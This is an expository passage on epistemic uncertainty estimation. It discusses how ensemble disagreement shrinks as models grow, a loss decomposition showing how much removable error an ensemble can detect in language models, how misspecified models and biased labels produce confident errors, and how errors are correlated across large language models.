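Jordahn and colleagues recommend local methods mainly when there is only enough memory for a few networks. By that reasoning, the last-layer approximation is a better choice than SWAG, which stored up to 100 past weight vectors for each network. Two plain networks need far less memory than one SWAG network and had a lower negative log-likelihood on all three datasets in the table.

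### Disagreement shrinks as models grow

Researchers often judge local scores by how well they match a deep ensemble, but an ensemble's disagreement can also mislead. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) shows that this disagreement can vanish without anything being learned. If half of all trained networks give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the mutual information is 0.37. If we instead average the networks in random groups of 16 and treat each average as one model, most groups predict something near 0.5, and the mutual information between groups is only about 0.02. The disagreement is now inside the groups, so the entropy formula counts it as aleatoric uncertainty.

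Kirsch proves that the disagreement between groups of networks goes to zero as the groups grow. In an experiment with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, larger groups disagreed less about pictures of house numbers and were somewhat worse at detecting that these pictures were unlike the training data.

Kirsch hypothesizes that large networks do this averaging internally. A wide layer sums the contributions of many units, so two wide networks might produce similar outputs even though their parts differ. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on handwritten digits, mutual information fell on both familiar and foreign images as the layers got wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. The AUROC for detecting clothing rose slightly, so the ranking of the images did not get worse as the scores fell. A threshold chosen for a small network could therefore miss many foreign inputs when applied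 to a larger one.

Kirsch looked for the hidden variety by training masks that cut ten sub-networks out of one wide network. The sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. But the training rewarded masks for being different, so it may have created this disagreement instead of uncovering it. Kirsch accepts that the results don't prove the hypothesis. Another possible explanation is that, in theory, infinitely wide networks all learn the same function under certain conditions, whatever their starting weights.

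### The share that an ensemble can detect

Less disagreement is a problem only if it shrinks faster than ignorance does. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied this in language models by splitting the loss. Let E be the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. Let L̄ be the average loss of the ensemble's members, and L_ens the loss of their combined prediction. Then

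L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_ens) + (L_ens − E)

The left side is the loss that better knowledge could remove, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treat as epistemic uncertainty. The first term on the right is the improvement from combining the members. It is zero when all the members agree, so the researchers call it the visible part. The second term is the error that remains after combining the members, which you can't detect by comparing them.

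The table gives results on web text from August 2026 for three families of public models, each with several training runs per size. Losses are in nats per byte, and the visible part is corrected for the number of members.

| Family | Weights | Removable loss | Visible part | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million | 0.581 | 0.047 | 8.1% |
| Pythia | 405 million | 0.254 | 0.030 | 11.7% |
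| DataDecide | 7 million | 0.730 | 0.038 | 5.3% |
| DataDecide | 1.3 billion | 0.176 | 0.021 | 11.8% |
| Delphi | 447 million | 0.331 | 0.031 | 9.3% |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 0.113 | 0.016 | 14.4% |

From the smallest to the largest DataDecide model, the visible part fell by 46% and the removable loss by 76%, so the visible share more than doubled. This is consistent with Kirsch's finding that disagreement falls as models grow, because Kirsch measured the amount of disagreement and not its share. But the two findings don't establish that the visible share generally rises with model size. Accuracy in Kirsch's digit experiment hardly changed with width, so disagreement there may have fallen faster than ignorance.

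Whether the share rises depends on E, which nobody can measure directly. The table uses 0.334, the lowest loss any tested model achieved on this text, so it is an upper limit on E. Smaller values give smaller shares, and the trend would reverse if E were below a threshold that ranges from 0.14 to 0.20 across families. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' best estimate is 0.317, and their plausible range starts at 0.260, so a reversal seems unlikely.

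They also tested whether disagreement identifies the passages where models have most to learn, measured by how far their predictions are from a stronger model's. In the largest public models tested, disagreement explained 27% to 54% of the variation in this error, while the entropy of one model's predictions explained 10% to 27%. In the small byte-level models, entropy was the better predictor at every size.

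Even on the favourable reading, an ensemble misses most of the removable loss. Extrapolating to a trillion weights puts the share it reveals at 13% to 33%, depending on the family.

### Errors that no disturbance exposes

Probing misses some errors because the model can't represent the true function. Suppose y = x² plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and we fit a straight line to examples spread evenly between 0 and 1. With plenty of data, the best line is y = x − 1/6. It predicts −0.17 at x = 0, where the true average is 0, and 1.83 at x = 2, where the true average is 4. The table compares these errors with the standard deviations from the Laplace approximation, assuming a wide prior and a known noise level.

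| Training examples | Standard deviation at x = 0 | Error at x = 0 | Standard deviation at x = 2 | Error at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 2.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.17 | 0.005 | 2.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.17 | 0.0005 | 2.17 |

The error at x = 0 is about eight standard deviations with 100 examples and more than 800 with a million. A deep ensemble does no better. Each dataset has only one best line and every training run converges to it, so the members make identical predictions at every input.

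In *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, Swinburne and Perez (2024) describe the general problem that standard Bayesian uncertainty vanishes as the data grow, even when no parameter setting reproduces the truth. They propose a different posterior that keeps some spread to account for the model's error.

If a model also estimates the noise variance, its estimate will include this error. The line's squared error averages 1/180, so the estimate approaches 0.0156, although the true value is 0.01. *JUCAL* makes the same point about ensembles of linear models, and argues that the problem disappears when the models are flexible enough.

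In practice, a neural network may fail to learn a function that it is flexible enough to represent. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, trained a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is simple but noisy on the right. Neural networks can represent this curve, but regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions, kept the ensemble members from learning the oscillations. They all made similar errors on the left, so the ensemble estimated low epistemic uncertainty there and far too much aleatoric uncertainty.

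Consistently wrong data can cause an error that probing misses, even when the model could represent the true function. Suppose a faulty instrument makes every label too high by 1 in the two-weight model with 100 examples at (1, 0). The prediction is wrong by 1, but its variance is still 0.01, and 10,000 such examples would reduce the variance to 0.0001. Any model that fits these data makes the same error, so no disturbance that preserves the fit can reveal it.

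Language models, including those from different companies, often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common. False statements in the training data could cause these shared errors, but so could tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key.

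Disagreement among models can reveal shared errors that a majority vote fails to correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed the same question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was wrong on 15.7% of the questions, while the best single model was wrong on 9.5%. All 15 models were wrong on only 1.6%, so in about nine out of ten of the vote's errors, at least one model gave the correct answer and the disagreement could have served as a warning. Slightly disturbed copies of one model would probably give fewer such warnings, because they share the same training data and stay in the same basin.
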